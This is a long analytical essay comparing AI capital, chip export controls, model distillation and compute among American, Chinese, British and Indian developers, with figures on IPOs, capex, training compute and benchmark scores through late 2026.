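Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. This is about 23 times what the six companies raised in Hong Kong, and 58% of Rhodium's forecast for all Chinese AI capex in 2026. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

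TMTPost's total of $107.3 billion for the same listing must include other money. Banks that manage a listing can usually sell up to 15% more shares than planned, which would explain why some reports put SpaceX's June listing at $75 billion and others at $85.7 billion. An extra 15% would bring Anthropic's total only to about $93.5 billion, so TMTPost may also be counting a separate private sale.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 5% of the company at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. DeepSeek sold 17% for less than a fifth as much money. The difference is mostly due to Anthropic's higher revenue. Relative to revenue, DeepSeek's valuation is much higher than Anthropic's, so Chinese investors are not undervaluing it.

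Chinese developers also listed much earlier in their growth. OpenAI has far more revenue but has stayed private. According to Huxiu, Sam Altman told *Fortune* in September that the company would not list in 2026 because of the current state of AI safety and because it faced no financial pressure. OpenAI can raise $122 billion privately, so it has no need to list soon. Z.ai and MiniMax could not raise money privately on that scale, and now that they are listed, they depend on how investors feel about technology shares in general.

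### Money or chips

Stan reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects financing constraints to be "probably more decisive" than chip shortages in the long run. One way to test this is to look at what happened when one of the two constraints eased.

Rhodium Group's own data suggest that chips have so far limited hyperscalers more than money has. In 2025 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow, yet Tencent's capex drifted down because it had trouble getting AI chips. In 2026 Chinese factories supplied more chips, and access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to be easing. Planned capex doubled, even as free cash flow disappeared.

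A rough calculation suggests that a lack of money will not stop them in 2027 either. In the first half of 2026, the three companies had capex of 208 billion yuan and free cash flow of minus 16 billion, so their operations brought in 192 billion, or 92% of what they spent. If their capex in 2027 is 39% above the current annual rate and their operations bring in no more than now, capex would be 578 billion yuan and operating cash 384 billion, leaving a gap of 194 billion ($29 billion). ByteDance alone borrowed that much in September. At Tencent's borrowing rate of 2.8%, the interest would be about 5.4 billion yuan a year. The companies could cover such a gap for several years, but not indefinitely.

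Other evidence also suggests that chips are a tighter constraint than money. Huxiu's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026) reports that David Cheng, an investor at the venture firm DCM, visited Chinese AI companies and heard an estimate that the United States has more than ten times the effective compute of all Chinese developers combined. If that is right, the gap in compute is larger than the 6-to-1 gap in data-centre spending, as one would expect when the best chips are hard to buy at any price. The comparison is loose, since compute reflects several years of investment and the spending ratio covers only one. In November, Tencent and Alibaba warned that a new US rule against renting restricted chips abroad would slow their AI growth, and neither blamed a lack of money.

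Wright's prediction is more convincing for independent developers. They lack steady profits and collateral, their margins are shrinking, and they rent compute from hyperscalers at prices that rise when chips are scarce. Liang's complaint that DeepSeek couldn't afford the largest models reflected both a lack of money and a shortage of chips. If China's chip factories eventually produce enough, money will become the main limit for everyone. Wright may mean this by "the long run", but nobody can yet say when it will happen.

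Beijing's caution also restrains spending. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* notes that officials have warned companies against "disorderly competition" in AI to avoid the overcapacity seen in solar panels and electric cars. Some Chinese companies may be spending less than they can afford in order to stay on good terms with the government.

### What a downturn would do

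Several analysts argue that China's financing would hold up better if the AI boom ended. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) makes this case, and Cytera's *The AI Financial Fault Line* (2026) describes how it might happen. American AI depends on private investors, who can withdraw quickly. Suppliers have also taken on some of their customers' financial risk, as when Nvidia agreed to provide up to $105 billion in guarantees for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. If demand falls short, the supplier loses sales and may also have to pay its customer's bills. The Chinese state, which wants technological independence more than quick returns, could refinance weak projects and keep construction going. Cytera acknowledges that this would waste money and add to local governments' debts.

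AI financing in the United States carries real risk. In its November 2026 financial stability report, the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI financing had made the global financial system more vulnerable. The Bank estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank put their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That total includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, some of which the companies would have to pay only if things went wrong.

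Bond investors had become more hesitant even before the autumn. In February they placed orders for almost five dollars of bonds for every dollar that hyperscalers offered, but by July they ordered less than two dollars' worth, according to an economist at the investment firm Apollo whom Huxiu cites.

The drop in share prices in the autumn was a mild test of both systems. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Chinese shares had been falling since the summer and had lost much more. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology companies, was down nearly 40% from its June peak by mid-October, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). By late November, companies in three Chinese technology indices had lost $1.7 trillion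 in value since the end of June, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *中 기술주 지수 시총, 2300조 증발* (안, 2026).

These numbers look bad for the claim that China is more resilient, but the STAR 50 had risen by about 75% between April and June and traded at more than 80 times its companies' expected annual earnings. A rise of 75% followed by a fall of 40% leaves an index 5% above where it began. State support seemed to help on the worst days. On 6 November, when the American sell-off reached Asia, the Shanghai Composite fell by only 1.1%, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026).

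The leading developers could still raise money. DeepSeek completed its second round and Anthropic its record listing in the same week of November. Weaker companies found it harder. Z.ai's shares fell by 10% on 13 November and MiniMax's by more than 8%, as 陈 (2026) reports in *恒生科技指数跌超3%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫*. A company whose share price halves must issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount. According to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), the crash has also hurt Beijing's effort to persuade savers to help pay for AI by buying shares.

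China's state could afford to step in, since Huxiu puts AI at only 1.5% to 2% of all Chinese investment even in 2027. But it might not rescue model developers, because Rhodium Group expects even a more aggressive state to keep its money in chips. Its *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) finds that a growing share of bank lending goes to state-owned companies and a shrinking share to private ones. That would help state-owned China Mobile keep building data centres, but not private model developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax.

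Beijing may be unwilling to keep building data centres without enough demand. An official Communist Party publication warned in November against data centres without enough customers, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). More than half of China's new computing centres in the first half of 2026 used finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it in instalments. Fifteen leasing companies have already taken losses because one heavily indebted operator in Sichuan went bankrupt.

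A long slump would therefore probably slow new data centres more in the United States than in China, but leave China's independent developers short of money. American companies would also enter the slump with nearly twice China's data-centre capacity and far more advanced chips, which they could keep using after they stopped building.

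## Chip controls and distillation

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips. But these companies can get part of the benefit of American spending without paying for it by training their own models on the output of American ones, which is called distillation. This makes it harder to judge what capital is worth from the capability gap between American and Chinese models, because the controls make Chinese spending look less productive and distillation makes it look more productive.

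### Four years of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. The bureau expected AI to strengthen the Chinese military, so it wanted to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

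The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H800 met the first condition but not the second, so Chinese companies could buy it legally, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on it. The next rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), ended those sales that October. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed.

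In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to an AI processor. The controls affected Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei as well as companies that wanted to buy from Nvidia.

US chip export policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration had also begun requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. It agreed to grant the licences that summer.

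The biggest relaxation came in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau had presumed that it would refuse any application to sell China a chip as good as Nvidia's H200. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers such applications case by case. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

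The H200 carries out about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, below the new limit of 21,000. China could now apply for a chip with nearly seven times the rated speed of the H20, whose TPP is about 2,400. The seller must certify that the sale will not make any American customer wait longer, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers.

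Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau restricted this in November 2026 with a rule written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

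Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million, so a Chinese company needs a licence to rent even the computing power that DeepSeek used for a two-year-old model. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

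Suppliers had become stricter even before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. After the rule, some sellers went further and refused to supply any cloud company that rented capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about 9% of Rhodium's forecast for Chinese AI capex in 2026, although some of the contracts probably run for several years.

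### Each country's share of compute

Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure ignores differences in memory, connections and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, which tend to be weaker in those respects too.

Epoch AI has produced two sets of estimates:

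| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute owned at the end of 2025, by company | 71% (five hyperscalers alone) | just over 5% |

The estimates by country come from customs records and data on domestic production. Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the estimates, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

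Company estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* and *Hyperscalers control most compute* imply that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle together owned about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies. By country, the American advantage is only about 7 to 1.

Smuggling could explain part of the difference between 5% and 10%. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about 1.1 million. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's count by company missed all the smuggled chips, adding them would raise China's share from about 5% to nearly 10%.

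The amount of compute China rents is even more uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If China has 2 million of its own, Chinese companies use between 13% and 55% of the world's AI compute. The upper figure is far-fetched, because it would leave American companies with less than half of the world's compute. But even 670,000 would add a third to China's own stock, and the November rule puts much of this rented compute at risk.

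China's own chip output is also uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly three quarters of an H100's peak speed, so meeting that target would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the world total.

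Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI servers but has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so they attribute the gap to Huawei's chips, which are slower than Nvidia's and use more power for the same work.

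### What distillation saves

Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". The teacher solves a problem, writes a program or works through a task, and the student learns to predict each word of the result, as it did with books and websites in pretraining.

Distillation saves the most on hard problems. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts and a teacher model solves it once in two. In reinforcement learning, the student needs about 100 attempts to produce one success to learn from, whereas a developer who uses the teacher needs about two. The advantage shrinks as the student improves, and the developer of the best model has no stronger teacher to use. Distillation therefore lowers costs much more for followers than for the leader. The leader benefits mainly by distilling its own large models into smaller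 ones that are cheaper to run.

DeepSeek measured this effect with its own models in the R1 paper. It trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, and the model solved 47.0% of the problems in a school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the model solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%.

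Much smaller collections can also be useful. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

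*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, while matching the previous frontier costs tens of millions, about one fortieth as much. The lower estimate assumes that the follower improves an existing open-weight model with reinforcement learning and distillation, so someone else has already paid for pretraining. Moonshot and DeepSeek pretrain their own models and then give them away, so the 40-to-1 ratio applies better to companies that build on those models than to Moonshot and DeepSeek themselves.

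### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it greatly reduced their costs and development times. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

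Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but all three came out months after R1 appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year, but the newer American models can't explain why the original R1 was so good.

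The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot must therefore have pretrained the 2.8-trillion-parameter model largely without Fable 5's answers. If the claim is right, those answers probably contributed only to the last stages of training, though they could still have improved K3's results on agent tasks.

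Even a small amount of distilled text can be very valuable if a developer uses it late in training. The 32-billion-parameter student improved greatly with only 800,000 examples. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining text and would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a measurement that would settle the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the agencies' advisory and Anthropic's separate disclosures describe campaigns against American models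 but do not show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on such campaigns.

Chinese models' weakness at hacking offers a little evidence for Washington's view. American developers train their models to refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a rival can collect fewer useful answers about it. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 both did much worse at hacking than the best American models. But V4 also did badly at rewriting software and solving abstract puzzles, which American models don't refuse to do, so a shortage of answers to copy can't be the whole explanation.

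Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold. In the invented example at the start, a threefold reduction is worth 4.8 points, or about three months. That would make distillation important, but Chinese developers would still have had to do most of the catching up in other ways.

### Did the controls preserve the American lead?

China's small share of compute is the best evidence that the chip controls worked. Electricity doesn't limit China's compute, and in 2025 money didn't either, at least for the largest companies.

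Some of the compute gap would exist anyway, because American companies spend about six times as much on data centres. The controls probably raise this ratio, since a company that can't get chips has less reason to build. If China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, the difference is worth three points in the invented example, or a little under two months of a seven-month lag. The true effect could be larger, particularly if developers start using AI systems for most of their research, because those systems need chips to run.

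Chinese models' lag behind American ones fell from fourteen months in May 2024 to between four and five in July 2026, even as the rules got stricter. The lag might have fallen further without the controls, so this doesn't show that they failed. Chinese companies could also buy the H800 until October 2023, and such chips remain useful for years. V3 therefore shows what a company could do with chips that the first version of the rules allowed, not what it could do under the later versions.

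Critics argue that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient and encouraged them to release open-weight models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, give the most detailed evidence. They counted how often programmers "forked", or made their own copies of, language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward subjects such as compressing models and running them cheaply.

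The difference of 0.131 is about one additional fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is only an association. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and interest in language models surged everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese programmers would have needed open ones even if chips had been plentiful.

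Forks also measure how programmers use models rather than why companies release them. Meta had as many chips as it could pay for and still released Llama's weights, so a company can choose openness without being short of chips. A newcomer may give its model away to win users from better-known rivals. A chip shortage does add a reason, because a company that can't serve millions of customers itself can let other companies run its model on their own hardware.

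The case that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient is stronger, at least for DeepSeek, which designed part of V3's training around the H800's slow connections. But American companies could adopt most of DeepSeek's methods, so this inventiveness doesn't necessarily reduce the American lead. On balance, the controls have probably preserved a few months of that lead. They have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which could matter more in the long run, though Huawei's Inner Mongolia data centre suggests that this benefit is still years away.

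### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of chips

Rhodium expects finance to become the tighter limit in the long run, and prices offer one way to test that. A company that lacks only money pays the same price as everyone else and buys fewer chips, whereas if chips are scarce, Chinese buyers with money bid the price up. Udinmwen reports a markup of $2.8 million on restricted Nvidia hardware, which must be for a system with many chips. Part of the markup compensates sellers for legal risk, but it also shows that some buyers have money and still can't get chips through normal channels.

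The use of H200 licences could provide better evidence of whether chips or money is the limit for Chinese companies. Chips are the limit if the companies buy everything the Bureau approves and ask for more, while money is the limit if they can't afford all the approved chips. This test works only if Beijing lets companies buy freely, and Beijing has at times discouraged them from buying American chips to support domestic ones.

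Comparing Chinese companies with each other also helps, because they face the same controls with very different budgets. Of the six models that set a Chinese record on Epoch AI's index between January and July 2026, Moonshot made three, Alibaba two and Z.ai one. Alibaba is much richer than the other two, but its money gave it no clear advantage. The comparison is limited, though, because Alibaba also needs chips for its cloud customers, and nobody outside these companies knows how many chips each used for research.

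The November rule offers another way to test whether chips or money limits Chinese developers more. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk further export restrictions. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China and to use overseas data centres for running finished models. If well-funded companies such as DeepSeek then still have cash to spend but release models that are weaker or later than their earlier progress would suggest, the cause is probably a shortage of chips. If they replace the lost capacity at home and only the poorer developers fall behind, money matters more than chips.

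## Spending and results among American companies

Comparing American and Chinese developers mixes the effects of money with those of chip controls and distillation. American companies can all buy Nvidia's best chips and face the same laws, so comparing them with each other shows more clearly whether spending produces a lead. The comparison is still imperfect because Google also designs its own chips and gets computing power more cheaply than its rivals.

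### Five companies in late 2026

The compute figures in this table are median estimates in H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which also gives most of the spending figures. All scores except xAI's are from version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index.

| Company | Raised privately, first half of 2026 | Known AI spending in 2025 | Compute in use, end of 2025 | Best score, November 2026 |
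|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $95.6 billion | $6.8 billion on computing | 1.19 million | 65 |
| OpenAI | $122 billion | $16.3 billion on computing | 1.74 million | 62 |
| Google | uses profits and debt | $16.8 billion, mostly on AI research | 1.58 million | 60 |
| Meta | uses profits and debt | $15 billion on one hiring deal | 1.00 million | 44 |
| xAI | $20 billion | computing costs up by $3.5 billion | 0.64 million | 61 in August, on an older version |

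Anthropic's score of 65 is for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon come next among the companies' best models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta's score of 44, from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, is for Muse Wonder, not the separate Muse Wonder Full.

OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on computing in 2025, yet Anthropic scores three points higher. Anthropic's record listing on 19 November came too late to pay for Fable 5.2. The lead is narrow, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reverses it, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. But even a tie would be a poor return on OpenAI's extra spending.

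OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much usable compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, a smaller gap than the one in their spending. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The figure for Anthropic is uncertain because it relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

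OpenAI also used about half its compute to serve customers, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. If Anthropic's research share was 60%, for example, OpenAI had only 1.2 times as much compute for research, which makes a near tie much less surprising.

Meta's results are harder to explain. Its AI division had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, but Muse Wonder is 21 points behind Fable 5.2 and three behind China's best model, MiniMax-M4. Meta also isn't saving money by having the model do less work on each answer. An average task on the index costs $6.95 with Muse Wonder and $1.27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 in October.

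The size of Meta's gap depends heavily on the tests. On the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. On version 5, the same models score 37 and 57, so the gap grew from 5 points to 20 though neither model changed. Muse Wonder Full led one of version 5's nine tests, on professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It wasn't among the top six models overall, so its overall score in October was probably no higher than 50.

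Google's ranking among AI developers changed faster than its budget could have. At the end of 2025, it owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's AI compute. Yet on 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it behind six other developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Ten weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon was within five points of the leading model.

xAI, which SpaceX has renamed SpaceXAI, had the least compute of the five. Its Grok 4.6 nevertheless came within two points of the leader in August, as Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports. By then xAI had more compute than the table shows, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The other companies were growing too, and the lack of comparable estimates for late 2026 is a weakness of the whole comparison.

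### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Epoch AI has estimated the compute for some individual training runs, which allows a closer comparison for 2025. Its label for each estimate shows how much confidence it has in the compute figure:

| Model | Release | Training compute | Confidence | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Likely | 141.6 |
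| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Speculative | 150.0 |

Grok 4 used an estimated 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 2.6 points lower. Both compute figures are speculative, and Epoch AI warns that the one for Grok 4 relies on xAI's often vague public statements. But the two estimates would have to be off by a combined factor of 7.6 for the models to have used equal compute. The score difference is also fairly secure, since the upper end of Grok 4's margin of error is 149.4.

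The earlier pair shows the same pattern, and its compute estimates are somewhat better. Grok 3 used more than ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later, but scored 2.9 points lower. Their margins of error overlap slightly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model, which probably accounts for part of its advantage.

These figures cover only final training runs, so they don't show that OpenAI beat a better-resourced rival. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, nearly twice as many as xAI's 203,000, so xAI must have put a much larger share of its compute into a single run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including the experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. OpenAI had more compute overall and made the better model, so the example mainly shows that a big final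 run is a poor substitute for research.

GPT-5's training run was also small partly because a larger one would have taken longer, and Epoch AI believes that OpenAI chose not to wait because of competition. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5 had. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the largest training runs behind 2026 models, probably including the one for Anthropic's Mythos 5, used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 2.6 times the estimate for Grok 4 and about 20 times the estimate for GPT-5. If the post is right, better methods let OpenAI use a small run for one generation, but the leading companies still had to pay for much larger runs a year later.

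### Talent, focus and users

In 2025 Meta hired many researchers away from rivals and spent $15 billion on a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in Scale's chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg promised the new team "by far the greatest compute per researcher". The spending brought Meta back near the frontier within about a year. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Meta's previous release, Llama 4. It scored 52 on the index at the time, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

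Google and Meta also need AI chips for their other large businesses, so total capex exaggerates how much more they can spend on frontier models than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to support. About half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, used 46% of the company's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta used roughly half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

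But this can't explain Muse Wonder's low score, because the 1.00 million H100-equivalents in the table already exclude Meta's other uses. Competing priorities might still matter in ways that are harder to measure, such as how much attention managers give to the models.

Developers can also learn from how people use their products. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Google and Meta also reach enormous audiences, so Anthropic's lead can't come from having more users. The type of user may matter more. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, ranks it first in sales of AI to businesses, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI agrees with that order but doesn't rely on the firm's market shares. Professional work could be more useful for training than casual conversation, because a developer can often check whether the result is right. This is still a guess, because the companies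 don't publish how much their models gain from user data.

A good model can also lead to more compute, because it brings in money for chips. Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, to meet growing demand for its models. It now pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity that includes all of Colossus 1, a data centre SpaceX had used for xAI's models. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October. If the company with the best model in 2027 also has the most compute, that may be partly because its earlier models were ahead.

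### Necessary but not sufficient

Meta has shown that having enough capital doesn't guarantee first place, and so did Google in September. Capital may still be necessary to lead. Comparing these five companies can't disprove that, because all of them are rich. Even xAI, with the least compute, had about 30 times the 20,000 chips that Liang reportedly claimed for DeepSeek in May 2026.

The five companies also have amounts of compute too similar for a comparison to show much about the effect of money. OpenAI had 2.7 times as much compute as xAI. In the invented example at the start, where a tenfold increase adds ten points, that advantage adds 4.4 points, or less than three months of progress. A good research decision or a well-timed release could easily outweigh it. The gaps between American and Chinese developers are much larger, so money could matter a great deal between the two countries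 even though it doesn't determine the order among the American companies.

The case that AI companies need large amounts of capital is strong only for taking the lead. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from a well-funded American company. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the lead with much less capital, which suggests that following closely requires less.

A better test would include American companies with little money. The most likely candidates are start-ups that build open-weight models as alternatives to the Chinese ones, such as Arcee AI, Reflection AI and Poolside. They have struggled to interest venture investors, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told the newspaper.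 Investors may doubt that a company can earn much from a model it gives away. Jason Warner, a co-founder of Poolside, sees vast demand for a capable American open model, though he has a commercial interest in that view.

Chinese developers held the top places among open-weight models in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, scored 46, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed with 32 each. That fits the idea that American start-ups need more capital to compete. These start-ups struggled to raise money in the best-funded AI market in the world, so national totals are a poor guide to any one company's situation.

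Reflection AI, however, has a large computing budget by Chinese standards. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing, or $1.8 billion a year, which is about 13 times Denain and Wu's figure for MiniMax's research compute. If Reflection uses all of that capacity and its models still trail the Chinese ones, a lack of capital will be a poor explanation for the gap.

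## What smaller sums have bought in the United Kingdom and India

No British-owned or Indian-owned company makes a general-purpose model close to the best American and Chinese ones. American AI companies raise far more private investment than British or Indian ones, but in 2025 Chinese companies raised only 2.1 times as much as British companies and three times as much as Indian ones. In the invented example at the start, advantages of that size give a lead of two or three months. China's actual lead over both countries is much greater, so most of it must come from things the private totals leave out.

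### British start-ups and public money

Most of the British AI companies that raise large sums don't build general language models. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, and Ineffable Intelligence together raised about $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Wayve raised $1.05 billion in 2024 for self-driving software, and Nscale raised $1.1 billion in 2025 to build data centres. Of these companies, Ineffable is the closest to frontier research. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and he wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human text. Because this method is different, the scores of today's language models are a poor guide to Ineffable's chances.

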